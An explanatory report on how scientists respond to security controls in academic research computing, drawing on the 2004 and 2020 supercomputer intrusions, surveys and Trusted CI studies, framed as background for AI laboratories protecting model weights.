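# Security in academic research computing: which controls scientists accept, and what this suggests for AI laboratories

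## What is research computing, and why is it secured differently from office computing?

Research computing is the shared computers, storage, networks and software that scientists use for their research. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds research across the sciences, pays for much of it in the United States. NSF uses a broader term, cyberinfrastructure, which also covers the connected instruments, data collections and staff. *A Vision for Securing NSF's Essential Scientific Cyberinfrastructure* (Basney, Benninger and colleagues, 2023) reports that NSF had a budget of $8.8 billion in fiscal year 2022 and spent nearly $2 billion of it on building and running major and mid-scale facilities. Their equipment includes telescopes, ships, sensor arrays and supercomputers.

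A security control is a technical or procedural measure meant to prevent, limit or detect a security failure. Many familiar controls suit offices, where one employer owns the machines, hires the users and chooses the software. Usually none of this is true of a research system. Its users often have the skill to get around a control that obstructs them, and some can take their work elsewhere, so the protection a control gives depends partly on whether scientists keep using it. AI companies face a related problem. Their research staff also work on large shared computers, and their most valuable files are model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, which anyone who copies them can use to run the model.

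### A week on another university's supercomputer

Imagine an astronomer who studies exploding stars. The supercomputer she uses belongs to a university several states away, where nobody employs or supervises her.

On Monday she logs in from home. Her laptop connects through SSH (Secure Shell), a standard method for opening an encrypted session on a remote computer, to a login node, a machine that many users share. They edit files there, prepare programs and queue jobs, which a scheduler later runs on other machines called compute nodes. She proves who she is with an SSH key, a cryptographic file that lets its holder log in without typing a password. The login node uses a matching public key, stored on the supercomputer, to verify that her laptop holds the private one. Nobody can guess such a key as they might guess a password, but anyone who copies the file can log in as her unless she has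 locked it with a passphrase, and the login node cannot detect whether she has. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) reduces that risk by requiring a second proof of identity, such as a prompt on her phone. This works smoothly when a person with a phone is present, but some of her logins come from a script that fetches results at three in the morning, when she isn't there to approve a prompt.

Guo (2024), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides a supercomputer into zones for access, management, computing and data storage, each of which has its own threats and may have its own security guidance. An attacker who gains an administrator's privileges could delete or falsify stored data. HPCwire (2023), a trade publication, reported from NIST's draft that threats to the computing zone include firmware flaws and side-channel attacks, in which one program infers another's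 secrets from traces such as timing.

An astronomer might download a simulation package written by a graduate student abroad, change forty lines and run it on two thousand processors, without anyone at the supercomputer centre having reviewed the code. An office administrator might block unapproved software, but supercomputers are meant to run new programs. The centre can instead limit what each account may do. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology gives new users restricted access and observes them for a time before giving them more, according to HPCwire's *Top HPC Players Creating New Security Architecture Amid Neglect* (2023).

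Moving ten terabytes of telescope images takes a little over two hours at 10 gigabits per second and more than nine days at 100 megabits per second. A firewall, which filters traffic between networks according to rules, can cause a slowdown of that size if it was designed for thousands of small connections, such as email and web pages, and has to inspect one enormous stream. Some universities therefore run a Science DMZ, a separate part of the campus network built for large scientific transfers, with its own security measures in place of the general campus firewall.

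By Friday, a collaborator in Chile needs to check the results before a deadline. The approved process is to apply for a guest account, which involves an identity check and perhaps several days of waiting. To save time, she adds his SSH key to her own account and approves the phone prompt whenever he logs in. Because they now share an account, the centre can no longer tell from its login records who did what, and it cannot lock him out without locking her out too. This is a workaround, a way of getting work done that bypasses a control, usually without harmful intent.

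These episodes are invented, but they match the difficulties that NIST lists for supercomputers: their size, performance requirements, mix of hardware and software, and sharing of resources among users with different security needs. In May 2026, NIST published versions of 60 of its standard controls adapted for these machines (NIST, 2026).

Scientific projects also run on email, browsers, web servers and ordinary file sharing, and common security practice works well for these, according to *Trusted CI Experiences in Cybersecurity and Service to Open Science* (Adams, Avila and colleagues, 2019). The paper reserves special treatment for equipment so unusual that no established practice exists for it. An astronomer has a good case for objecting to a firewall in the path of her ten terabytes of data, but a much weaker one for objecting to updates to her web browser.

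### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists usually sort what they protect into three goals.

- Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the information. It fails if a stranger copies the astronomer's unpublished draft.
- Integrity means that nobody can change data or programs without authority, and that accidental damage does not pass unnoticed. It fails if someone alters the brightness values in her images.
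- Availability means that authorised people can use the system and its data when they need them. It fails if the supercomputer is down while her star is fading.

Organisations rank these goals differently. Basney and colleagues give banks and hospitals as examples, and see it as an advantage that each NSF facility can set priorities to suit its own scientific mission. Most NSF-funded research, in fields such as astronomy, climate, physics and geology, is not subject to legal security requirements like those for medical records.

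Adams and colleagues write that open science, in which researchers mean to publish their data and methods, has a "relatively low need for confidentiality". If the astronomer's images will be public next year, a thief who takes them today does limited harm. But an undetected change to them could lead her to publish a false result that other groups then build on. Lost observing time can do just as much harm, because nobody can repeat an observation of a passing event. Basney and colleagues observe that after a cyberattack halted research at the ALMA telescope for 48 days in 2022, there was no way to learn what astronomers would have seen.

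Even research projects with little need for confidentiality hold some material that should be kept private, such as reviewers' comments, personal data and results that a rival would like to see early. Passwords and private keys must stay secret in even the most open project, since an intruder who steals one can corrupt data or stop the machine. Open projects can also be worth attacking for money. Adams and colleagues cite ransomware, with which attackers lock data and demand payment for its return. This works on any data its owner needs, whether or not it is secret.

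The ranking also affects how a scientist weighs a control. A control that mainly prevents copying takes up the astronomer's time to protect data she intends to give away. Her reluctance to use it may be reasonable for her own work, but it would be poor evidence of how people behave when their files must not leak.

### Working norms that controls disturb

Office controls tend to assume that the people who need access are employees. A scientific team may have members at a dozen universities in several countries, with guests who join for one paper. Trusted CI, the centre that advises NSF-funded projects on security, lists collaboration across countries and disciplines among the distinctive features of research computing. Responsibility for security is therefore spread across institutions. Adams and colleagues found that every NSF computing project they had worked with depended to some degree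 on a host institution's systems and policies, yet campuses generally could not supply a full security plan for a large project involving many institutions. The imagined astronomer is subject to her own university's rules, the supercomputer centre's and probably the telescope's.

Scientists also build their own tools. Basney and colleagues warn that software written for a single experiment, sometimes by people with no training in software engineering, can introduce vulnerabilities. According to Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory that now leads Trusted CI, a 2021 study by the centre found that most NSF major facilities developed software without any process for checking its security. Allowing only approved programs to run would remove much of the risk, but it would also prevent a good part of the research.

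The principal investigator, the scientist who leads a funded project and answers for its results, decides what the team works on and how it spends most of its money. A campus security officer may control the network, but has little say over a laboratory's priorities. NSF leaves security to whoever holds the award, so much depends on the attitude of a project's leaders. Adams and colleagues often saw projects with no dedicated security budget fail to carry out any of Trusted CI's recommendations, and the centre eventually required a project's management to agree to a written plan before joint work could start.

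Grants are short, and most are small. NSF supports tens of thousands of smaller projects that dissolve when their money ends, and knowledge of how to protect them is often lost. Adams and colleagues cite a study of US Department of Energy laboratories, which found that security spending was about 0.5 per cent of total budget. On a project of $1 million a year, that comes to $5,000. The same study found that the share rises as projects get smaller, but even several times $5,000 would not pay for a specialist. Time is also limited. If a team has two years left, a control that takes six months to set up uses a quarter of that time, even if the software is free.

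Most of these descriptions come from security staff who work alongside scientists. They have seen many projects from the inside, but mainly ones that asked for help, and their accounts do not measure how common each attitude is among researchers.

### Trusted CI, the adviser to NSF projects

Trusted CI grew out of two workshops, in 2010 and 2011, attended by representatives of 35 major NSF-funded projects. The organisers had set out to explore an institute that would produce security software, but found that participants needed expertise more urgently. Projects were diverting resources to acquire it, handling risks haphazardly and reinventing basic solutions. The organisers proposed an advisory centre instead, and NSF funded it in 2012 as the Center for Trustworthy Scientific Cyberinfrastructure. In 2015 it became the NSF Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. It reviews projects' security plans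 and software, trains staff, runs an annual summit and publishes guidance, including the Trusted CI Framework, a scheme for organising a security programme. Its statement of purpose includes the line "Cybersecurity should not dictate how science is done", and it has no power to compel projects to follow its advice.

Trusted CI's funding has grown. A $12.5 million renewal funded it through 2024 (NCSA, *Trusted CI collaboration receives $12.5 million renewal grant from NSF*, 2019), and the current award provides $6 million a year until September 2029 (Ockert, *Cybersecurity Center of Excellence Receives Five-year, $6M/Year Award from NSF*, 2024). With this award, leadership moved from the University of Illinois to Berkeley Lab, with staff at seven institutions.

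*Trusted CI News and Notes-February 2026* (Diaz-Gonzalez, 2026) described the centre's expansion into the secure use of AI in research and into the security requirements of NSPM-33, a presidential memorandum on protecting federally funded research. The May *Trusted CI Newsletter* (Diaz-Gonzalez, 2026) reported that the centre had held its first regional summit in Alabama in April and scheduled its annual summit for 27–29 October 2026. The work on NSPM-33 could change the centre's position, because its advisers, who have favoured flexibility, would be working with binding rules. Officials were still finalising those rules in 2026, according to *Beyond Regulated Data* (EDUCAUSE, 2026), a conference abstract from an association for university computing. The rules would apply to federally funded research at covered institutions, largely regardless of data type, so they could affect even an astronomer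 who holds nothing secret.

Trusted CI has produced or hosted much of the evidence on how scientists respond to security, and it has an interest in showing that its approach works. Its figures for how many projects it has reached need careful reading. Berkeley Lab credits it with helping the operators of more than 547 NSF projects. An earlier count of over 500, in the plan by Basney and colleagues, included any project whose people had attended a summit or a training event, while there were only a little over two dozen direct engagements. Attendance shows interest in security, but it doesn't show that anyone changed how they work.

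### Approval, compliance and continued use

"Acceptance" of a security control can mean several things. Stated approval is what people tell a surveyor or an interviewer about the control. Compliance under a mandate means following a rule because access, money or a job depends on it. Continued use without workarounds means that people keep using the control in their ordinary work without evading it, even when nobody is checking. The term is best kept for continued use, because a control protects little if its users bypass it.

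Friday's shared account shows how much these can differ. Suppose the supercomputer centre requires MFA and every account has enrolled. The astronomer may sincerely tell a surveyor that MFA is a good idea, and the login records show a valid second proof every time her account opens. But her collaborator is working under her name, and she is approving his prompts. A colleague down the corridor calls MFA a nuisance in every survey and has used it properly for years. A survey would rank the two of them in the wrong order, and the enrolment figure would count them the same.

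Real data have the same weakness. Adams and colleagues report that 36 of the 38 people who answered a survey about the 2018 summit said they would take part in future training there. These respondents had already chosen to attend a security meeting, and they were only stating an intention. The same paper gives a small example of evidence from behaviour. Trusted CI set up an online community on a commercial web service, few people used it, and the centre moved the discussion to email lists, which attracted at least as much use. Use of both was voluntary, so it provides some evidence of preference that a count of mandatory enrolments cannot.

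Compliance figures are weakest as evidence that scientists accept a control when they can't use the system without it. If logging in requires multi-factor authentication (MFA), enrolment reaches 100 per cent whatever users think of it. Annual audits are also limited, because they record the state of a system when its users expect an inspection.

Even long login records can mislead. A scientist who finds a control intolerable may copy her data to a laptop and stop logging in, and the records then cover only the people who stayed. To show that scientists kept using a system after a control was introduced, an investigator needs to compare use before and after, count the people who left, and search independently for workarounds, such as through interviews in which people can admit to sharing an account without losing their own accounts.

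## What have attackers done to research computing, and what changed afterwards?

After a break-in at a research computing centre, managers tend to impose new controls within days or weeks, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. People often say that scientists accept such controls once an attack has stopped their own work. Staff who cleaned up after two waves of attacks, in 2004 and 2020, wrote accounts detailed enough to test that claim, although they recorded far more about machines than about users.

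### How stolen passwords opened one centre after another in 2004

In April 2004, Stanford's computing department, ITSS, warned in an alert titled *Multiple UNIX compromises on campus* that an unknown attacker was breaking into research institutions and supercomputing centres. The attacker usually got in by cracking or intercepting a password.

Singer, who worked on security at the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC), explained how the intrusion spread in *tempting fate*, a February 2005 article. The intruder first gained root, meaning full administrator control, on a machine at one university and replaced its SSH program with an altered copy. When a scientist there logged in to a second site, the altered program recorded her username and password before encrypting them. The intruder then logged in to the second site as her, looked for a flaw that would give him root there, and repeated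 the process.

Security specialists call the underlying weakness transitive trust. SDSC trusted its users, and the users trusted machines at their own universities, so SDSC depended on machines it did not control. Most of its several thousand users worked at other institutions.

SDSC noticed the intruder in late March, when one of its systems emailed staff about a failed attempt to use administrator privileges. The logs showed a user logging in from a collaborating site and then, within a minute, from a cable modem in the Pacific Northwest. Staff had already installed the patch that should have stopped him from gaining root access, but they hadn't restarted the machine, so the patch had not taken effect.

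The intruder eventually gained root access to eight of SDSC's several hundred machines. A spokesman told reporters that the intruder had not reached the centre's infrastructure. The intruder then shut down a supercomputer's login node and quoted the news story in a message to its users. SDSC changed every user's password. Later the intruder erased a couple of home directories, and the centre disconnected itself from the internet until it had repaired the file server.

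On 8 April, SDSC (2004) publicly reported "no major interruptions in service". Singer gives few dates, so some of the damage may have come after that statement. Still, anyone who judged the attack by press statements would have thought it mild.

On 16 June 2004, the National Supercomputer Centre (NSC) in Linköping, Sweden, told users that intruders had stolen passwords from people logging in from compromised computers at Chalmers, a Swedish university (Nixon, 2004, *Security breach*). NSC disabled every account and sent out new passwords on paper. Its Monolith cluster was back in service on 18 June (Karlsson, 2004, *Monolith is back in service*). Four days later, NSC detected another intrusion, through an account whose "brand new password had been stolen, again" (Nixon, 2004, *Yet another intrusion*). The account's owner had presumably typed the new password on a computer that the intruder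 still controlled.

This time NSC disconnected itself from all other networks, which left it unable to tell users why. More intrusions followed within days. In *System status* (2004), Nixon traced them to altered SSH programs at a number of academic sites, which NSC had no power to repair. Monolith returned to full service on 9 July (Karlsson, *Monolith is once again back in service*, 2004), 23 days after the first notice. NSC (2006) called its case a small part of a wave of intrusions that reached hundreds of sites, including the physics laboratory CERN and US military installations. They are known as the Stakkato intrusions, after the alleged culprit's alias.

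### The same weakness in May 2020

Sixteen years later, an intruder again used stolen SSH credentials to move between academic sites. Infosecurity Magazine quoted the security team of EGI, a European federation of research computing centres, as saying that the attacker was "hopping from one victim to another". WeLiveSecurity (2020) reported that the team knew of victims in Europe, China and North America but could not confirm how the credentials had first leaked. Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers* cited a German journalist's count of at least nine supercomputers attacked in Germany alone, six of them offline at the time.

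Many scientists by then logged in with SSH keys. In *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*, Davenport (2026), a mathematician who led the University of Bath's response, explains why keys did not stop the spread. SSH keeps a file listing the remote machines a user has connected to, and a second file can record the username and key for each. An intruder who gets into one account can therefore see which machines to try next, and can log in to them if the private key is stored there without a passphrase.

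ARCHER, the UK's national supercomputer, was offline from 11 to 21 May. EPCC, the University of Edinburgh centre that ran it, describes the closure in *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report* (Simpson, Whiting and colleagues, 2020). Davenport gives the machine's size as 120,000 processor cores, so researchers lost up to 28.8 million core-hours in ten days. Scientists could run most of that work later, unlike the observations that astronomers lost at ALMA.

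Bath's cluster, Balena, had about 400 users, half of them students. Staff took it offline on 13 May and reopened it on 22 May. Davenport told a senior colleague that the intruders had probably reached Balena from other centres where Bath's users also had accounts.

The intruder moved between sites more easily than warnings about the attack did. The Jülich supercomputing centre told the German arm of Cray, which told Cray's British arm, which told the staff of ARCHER, a machine Cray had built. Davenport remarks on how weak the subject line was on the first email to reach Bath, and mail filters classed the university's own messages about the incident as spam. He adds that centres running the larger regional machines kept information among themselves, which left universities without a link to them much worse off than Bath.

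Journalists reported that the motive was cryptocurrency mining, but Davenport doubted this and thought the mining might be camouflage. In June 2026 he wrote that the academic community still did not know how the attackers had gained root access.

### What the centres changed

After the 2004 attack, SDSC put most of the new burden on its own staff. It shortened its patching cycle, which had been about a month, and gave restarts priority over keeping machines running. It also introduced two-factor login with a hardware token, but only on critical machines that administrators alone used. Singer still thought tokens for all users were too expensive, because of both the hardware and the support they would need. He also rejected a firewall, because it would have had to admit SSH connections, and the intruder was connecting over SSH like everyone else, often from the same outside machines.

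NSC also did more than close the holes the intruder had used. Nixon's *Status report* (2004) describes extra layers of hardening in the system's design, which delayed the reopening but required little of users beyond new passwords. In 2006 or later, the US centres linked by the TeraGrid network held weekly calls about incidents, shared a playbook and required one-time passwords for root access, according to slides from NCSA, a supercomputing centre in Illinois. These measures also affected mainly administrators.

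In 2020 the new controls affected ordinary scientists. ARCHER's users had to reset their passwords, upload new SSH keys and from then on use both to log in. This made logins harder to steal, though an attacker who compromised a user's laptop could still get both the password and the key.

The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) in Germany went further and barred SSH keys altogether. It took its systems offline in mid-May and reopened two of them under this ban in mid-June. KIT (2020) acknowledged that the ban caused "severe restrictions for the scientific communities", because automated programs could no longer log in. By 13 August, KIT had introduced two-factor login and allowed keys again. The second factor is a code from a hardware token or phone app, which expires so soon that an intruder who records it has very little time to use it.

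KIT offered two kinds of key. A key for interactive work can run any command, but its holder must also enter a code, though no more than once an hour. A "command key" needs no code, so a program can use it at night, but it can run only one command, which KIT's staff must approve first. Someone who steals a command key can do much less with it than with an ordinary key.

Both fear of another attack and cost may explain the wider reach of the 2020 controls. Singer had objected to the price of equipping and supporting thousands of users, but KIT's employees already had tokens for other services, and people elsewhere could install an app.

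### Did scientists change their minds?

After the attacks, scientists at ARCHER and KIT had to use a stricter login to regain access to the machines, so their compliance doesn't show that the attacks changed their minds about security. Evidence of that would have to come from voluntary choices, such as more people taking up an optional control after an attack than before it. None of the accounts from ARCHER, Bath or KIT includes such a comparison.

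ARCHER's helpdesk figures show how large that exercise was, though they measure only compliance. Simpson, Whiting and colleagues counted 226 self-service administrative queries in April 2020 and 2,476 in May, and attributed the rise to the compulsory resets. There were still 790 in July, according to the next *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report* (Simpson, Beech-Brandt and colleagues, 2020), so some users probably didn't come back until two months after the attack.

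Utilisation of the machine recovered from 82 per cent in the quarter of the attack to 92 per cent from July to September. This rules out a mass departure that left processors idle, but it doesn't show whether a smaller group stopped using the machine. ARCHER had been running at about its maximum capacity since the end of 2015, so if one scientist stopped submitting jobs, other people's work would have filled the gap. EPCC's annual survey doesn't show this either. The latest results in these reports, from 2019, scored overall satisfaction and eight aspects of the service, none of them security.

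Bath provides a little evidence of how users reacted. When another centre suggested disabling all SSH keys, Davenport noted that this would cause "significant user friction". The university instead required new passwords from people who had used Balena while it was under attack. Davenport decided against a reset for all 25,000 of its computer users, many of whom were about to sit online examinations. He dealt with one troubled user, which he called "good going". But he logged that case 28 minutes after the email about passwords went out, and others may have gone to the service desk, which opened for extra hours that weekend. Changing a password once is also much less demanding than giving a second proof of identity at every login.

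The fullest record of what users thought comes from a UK meeting of research software engineers, who write and maintain scientific programs, on 26 May 2020. Most of the national systems had been down since the attack. HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020) list 28 attendees and open the security discussion with the question "Is 2FA an overkill response here?" Someone feared that two-factor login (2FA) would "stymie research". The notes also call it a reasonable way to stop attackers moving between systems, because many researchers hold accounts on several, and say that US centres already used it widely.

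Most of the discussion then turned to making the control workable. Large transfers and automated workflows reuse one SSH connection many times, and requiring a new login at each step would break them. The attendees listed possible remedies, such as keeping an approved connection open for reuse or running workflow programs inside the supercomputer's security perimeter. They also wanted an event to compare the options.

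These were technically skilled people who supported other scientists. The notes give no names and record no vote, so the number who held each view is unknown. Even two weeks into the outage that followed the attack, they could see the case for two-factor login but still expected it to obstruct their work. Their conditional approval fits what happened at KIT, where a blunt version of the control broke automated research and the operators then changed it to suit that work.

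Better evidence would resemble the records of a planned change at SciNet, the University of Toronto's supercomputing centre. From October 2021 to January 2022, SciNet ran a pilot to replace passwords with SSH keys and held training sessions for users. Users could log in with either passwords or keys for most of that time. *Cybersecurity Training for Users of Remote Computing* (Ponce and van Zon, 2023) reports that the share of users with keys rose from 38 per cent in the first recorded week to 86 per cent in mid-December. It fell to 78 per cent after the holidays, then reached 89 per cent in the last full week before the deadline. It became 100 per cent on 22 January, when SciNet disabled passwords.

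Most of SciNet's users moved before they had to. They knew the deadline was coming, so even the 89 per cent figure is weak evidence that they preferred the change. But the weekly figures do distinguish people who moved early from those who waited until they were forced to. This comparison isn't possible at a centre that reopens after an attack with its new login already compulsory.

*Perspectives from 10 Years of NSF Science Cybersecurity* (Welch, 2021) argues that scientists care about security when advisers describe it in terms of trustworthy results, intact data and working instruments. Welch based this on his experience as director of Trusted CI and gave no measurements. If he is right, attacks could plausibly persuade some scientists, because ten days without a supercomputer shows them the value of a working instrument. The evidence from these centres shows that attacks changed what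 operators required, but not whether they changed what scientists would choose.

### Attacks that leave the machines running

Most of what the public knows about these attacks comes from cases in which a machine stopped or the intruder drew attention to himself. Ransomware always comes to light because the attacker has to ask for money. Welch cites a case study of one such attack on physicists and astronomers at Michigan State University. Theft of files is less likely to become public if the system keeps running, because the thief doesn't need to contact anyone and the centre doesn't have to explain a closure.

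Singer's experience shows how easily such a theft can escape notice. He learned that the intruder had copied his email inbox only because someone at another university found the copy and telephoned him. SDSC's logs showed no suspicious logins to his account, and the centre took weeks to work out that the intruder had read the files through a flaw in its file server. Singer was a security specialist who was already looking for this intruder, so an astronomer with unpublished results would have been less likely to discover a theft.

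The evidence from 2020 is no more reassuring. Another centre told Bath that its intruder had left behind what was probably a toolkit for altering log files, which investigators would use to look for theft. Davenport reported at the time that there was no evidence "either way" on whether the attackers had taken anything from Balena. The university's security manager also confirmed that data-protection law did not require a notification, so the intrusion would not have been disclosed under that law.

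The 2004 activity may have included theft of valuable secrets. The Department of Justice's *Swedish National Charged with Hacking and Theft of Trade Secrets* announced an indictment that accuses the alleged Stakkato of intrusions at NASA and the network manufacturer Cisco, including two counts of misappropriating Cisco's trade secrets. Trusted CI's *Advancing Trustworthy Science* asserts that research infrastructure continues to suffer "scientific data theft", but it is a proposal for security funding and therefore a poor basis for estimating how often such theft happens.

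Attacks that interrupt work are therefore overrepresented among the known cases, compared with attacks that only copy data. This also limits what can be learned from these cases about whether scientists accept security controls, because the scientists in them had lost access to their machines for days or weeks and had a reason to want protection. Scientists whose files are quietly copied lose no working time and may never learn about the intrusion.

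## What do scientists say about security, and who was asked?

Advisers who work with scientists often attribute scientists' friction with security staff to a clash of cultures. Welch, then director of Trusted CI, set out this view in *Mingling at the Dance*, a 2016 EDUCAUSE Review blog post. He writes that a scientist on a short grant concentrates on the science. She worries about her project's integrity but rarely describes that worry in the terms a security specialist would use. When she looks for security advice, she finds a lot of it, often contradictory, and doesn't know where to begin. Welch adds that people often wrongly assume that a project with nothing confidential has no security concerns.

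He advised security staff to start from whatever worries the scientist and explain how security bears on it, to allow for her collaborators elsewhere, and to give her advice in small pieces that do a lot of good quickly. In EDUCAUSE Review's *Mingling at the Dance (2020 Update)* (2020), Welch judged that these lessons still held, and warned that strong confidentiality controls can harm open science. He pointed to two full workshops on how to talk to researchers, one of them at a conference for security professionals. The turnout suggests that security staff wanted help in dealing with scientists, but it shows little about what scientists thought.

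Neither post contains data, but a survey could test Welch's thesis. If Welch is right, scientists and security staff should give different answers about what could go wrong and which controls are worth the trouble.

### The 2020 survey of scientific data security

The survey closest to such a test appears in *Scientific Data Security Concerns and Practices* (2020), by Adams, Avila and colleagues in the Trustworthy Data Working Group. The group's members came from Trusted CI and other organisations that support research data and computing. It advertised an online questionnaire on Trusted CI's blog, Twitter feed and mailing list, and on the lists of about a dozen related communities, including associations of campus computing staff. The questionnaire received 111 responses between 21 April and 31 May 2020. Nobody knows how many people saw the invitation, so the survey has no response rate.

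Four questions invited written answers. Adams and colleagues read these and counted how many respondents raised each theme. Some of their counts are below.

| Theme in the written answers | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Wrong conclusions and other effects on results | 44 |
| Harm to a scientist's or institution's reputation | 27 |
| Integrity of the scientific process | 18 |
| Loss of public trust in science | 15 |
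| Loss of funding | 15 |
| Wish for guidance, training or audits | 13 |
| Encryption | 4 |
| Restrictions too cumbersome to work with | 3 |
| Threats from insiders | 1 |

The low count for cumbersome restrictions is the figure most relevant to acceptance. Adams and colleagues suggest it might indicate "a level of comfort or acceptance" with existing policies, but it is too weak to support that reading, mainly because of who answered.

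Most respondents worked in IT support, either running research computing or helping scientists to use it, and 20 per cent were security professionals. Only 39 per cent described themselves as users of scientific data and 31 per cent as creators of it. These shares overlap, because 90 of the 110 people who answered the question ticked more than one role. Between 39 and 70 per cent therefore used or created data, and some of those people also had support jobs. People who choose or operate a control are less likely to call it an obstacle than people who have to work around it. Scientists who find security intolerable are also unlikely to subscribe to Trusted CI's mailing list.

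The wording of the questions also matters. The working group asked why the trustworthiness of data is important, what happens when data are untrustworthy, which extra tools people would like, and whether they had anything to add. "Wrong conclusions" is the obvious answer to the question about untrustworthy data. The group did not ask which controls get in the way, so anyone with a complaint had to volunteer it. The most natural place to do so was the invitation to add something, which 34 people took up. If all three complaints came from there, they made up 9 per cent of those answers.

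Adams and colleagues quote four complaints about burdensome rules, though some may come from the same person. One complaint was that trustworthiness is an overblown concern that leads to "overly burdensome" requirements. Another was a fear of "new onerous requirements" whose only purpose would be to protect the institution from blame. A third was that two-factor login, firewalls and virtual private networks (VPNs, encrypted connections into an institution's network) made it "almost impossible to work outside of my office". The fourth, from someone who ran servers, was that misdirected policies were making them "prohibitively expensive" to manage.

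The same caution applies to what respondents left out. Adams and colleagues report that nobody commented on external threats, even though the survey was still open when intruders forced ARCHER and other European supercomputers offline. But the person with the servers did mention attackers who might use the machines for something more lucrative than altering data. The table shows what a mostly technical group thought of when asked about trustworthy data, so it can't be used to estimate how many scientists object to security controls.

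### Confidence in existing tools, and appetite for more

The multiple-choice answers seemed reassuring. Of the 111 respondents, 69 per cent said keeping data trustworthy was part of their job. About 71 per cent were confident in the data they used or produced, a quarter neither agreed nor disagreed, and 5 per cent expressed doubt. Most also thought their tools gave enough protection against unauthorised changes and attacks on reputation.

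Some of these answers may be mistakes. When the working group asked whether protecting trustworthiness is important, ten people disagreed, but their written answers suggested that nine of them had ticked the wrong end of the scale. Those nine were about 8 per cent of respondents, more than the 5 per cent who later doubted their own data, so some of that 5 per cent may have misread the scale too. Confidence is also poor evidence that data are safe, as the copying of Singer's inbox showed.

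Most people were open to doing more. When asked whether they would apply additional tools if given guidance, resources or support, 58 said yes, 46 said maybe and 7 said no. But the offer was hypothetical, it removed the main difficulties, and saying yes committed nobody to anything. The written explanations are more informative because they show what people thought was preventing them from doing more.

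Many of the 76 people who explained their answer couldn't name a tool they wanted. One wrote that it was hard to comment on technologies "that I am ignorant of". Others asked for encryption, ways of tracking where data came from, and help with government rules for sensitive information. One wanted a way to check the security of users' devices without limiting the users' control over them. Some worried about money and staff, including one whose organisation already lacked the people to carry out the policies it wanted. Another asked for a cheap, friendly audit that would find easy improvements and "not … rat us out to funding agencies".

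That last request shows a difficulty with asking scientists about security. If they think admitting a weakness could lose their project a grant, they have a reason to keep quiet, even with an adviser who wants to help.

The respondents also handled more sensitive material than the typical NSF-funded scientist. About half worked with personal, medical or controlled government information, or supported people who did, and a similar share said that regulations such as medical privacy law applied to their data. They may therefore have been more used to controls than most scientists, or more tired of them. Adams and colleagues publish no comparison of people with and without regulated data that could show which. They also do not compare scientists' answers with those of support staff, which would be needed to test Welch's thesis.

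### What software developers told Trusted CI

Interviews can uncover reasons that tick-box answers leave out. *The State of the Scientific Software World* (Adams, Avila and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of interviews by a Trusted CI team in the first half of 2021. The team approached nine scientific software projects and interviewed six, including Galaxy, Open OnDemand and the Vera C. Rubin Observatory. Each filled in a questionnaire, supplied code or a link to it, and then talked to the team for about an hour and a half.

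All nine projects had worked with Trusted CI before. The interviewers chose past collaborators to improve the odds that they would agree to be interviewed, and acknowledge that this may have biased the results towards people already interested in security. The findings are therefore probably too favourable, and projects less interested in security are unlikely to have done better where these nine had gaps.

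Most projects did no threat modelling, not even an informal discussion of who might attack their system, how, and with what consequences. Almost none had anyone responsible for coordinating security, so developers handled problems as they came up. A minority tested their software for security as well as for function. Most groups said their developers had never had formal security training.

Adams and colleagues trace much of this to how such projects begin. A graduate student or staff member writes a small program, other people start to use it, and it grows without a formal design. Project leaders often see grant money spent on security as money taken from science. The interviewers think putting off security is a false economy because adding it later can cost more, but they give no figures for any of the six projects.

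The developers had adopted some good practices without being pushed. Every project used version control, which records each change to the code, and bug-tracking software. All relied on standard encryption libraries instead of inventing their own. Besides any security benefit, these practices save programmers work or spare them a difficult task. Threat modelling, by contrast, takes time up front and helps only if it prevents an attack, which the programmer may never know about.

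The study comes closest to recording resistance in its section on newer security techniques. One project needed a safe way for several developers to share passwords, but some of its developers distrusted password managers, either because the provider might see the passwords or because one break-in could expose them all. Every project used two-factor login where their institution or the code-hosting service GitHub required it, but few used it where it was optional. One project team told the interviewers that it would rather not use two-factor login, and that people in its field commonly avoided it where they could.

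About half the projects had some process for learning about security flaws in software they depended on, and the rest had no official plan. One project didn't receive warnings about flaws in its libraries because there were too many of them.

Six projects are too few for percentages, and Adams and colleagues usually write "most" or "some" rather than give counts. Some of their statements also seem inconsistent. They say in one place that projects almost never reviewed their code internally, and in another that most projects reviewed new submissions. Perhaps projects checked new code but not old code.

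A much larger study of behaviour is consistent with the general picture. Beyer (2025), in *Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software*, ran an automated scoring tool on 3,248 research software repositories, most of them peer-reviewed. The average score was 3.5 out of 10. Few projects signed their releases, which lets users verify that nobody has tampered with a download, or used branch protection, which restricts who can change the main copy of the code. Because the tool examined repositories instead of asking questions, developers couldn't overstate their security. But a low score doesn't show whether a developer rejected branch protection or had never heard of it.

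### Telescopes, ships and the people who run them

In 2022 Trusted CI studied operational technology, the computers that sense or control physical things, such as a telescope's motors or a ship's winches. In *Findings of the 2022 Trusted CI Study*, a draft published that July, Adams, Gunter and colleagues (2022) draw on interviews at four NSF major facilities: the IceCube neutrino detector, the NOIRLab observatories, the Ocean Observatories Initiative and the US Academic Research Fleet. They thank 24 people by name, half of them from the fleet.

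When asked what one thing they would change about their organisation, interviewees at every facility wanted money for at least one full-time employee dedicated to security. One facility already had such a specialist, who had taken over work that colleagues had been doing on top of their own jobs.

The equipment made ordinary controls hard to apply. Some devices are meant to run for 15 to 30 years, often longer than the manufacturer will supply security updates. Security monitoring usually involves constantly sending logs over a network, and a ship with a slow, expensive satellite link may not have the capacity. The ship also can't simply carry a security specialist, because bunks are limited. Facilities therefore relied heavily on isolating equipment from networks, in some cases with an on-off switch that someone could accidentally leave on.

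Adams and colleagues found the sharpest division between the staff who ran the instruments and the staff who ran IT security. The two groups sometimes hardly spoke, which could leave instrument systems with no protection or under unsuitable rules written for office computers. The interviewers say both groups were interested in talking, and blame the gap mostly on organisational structure and each side's limited understanding of the other's technology.

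This complicates the two-cultures thesis. Welch attributes misunderstanding to the way scientists think and the time pressure they are under, but here it arose between two groups of technical staff who both took risk seriously. Putting them in the same department might reduce misunderstanding more than teaching either group to communicate in the other's terms.

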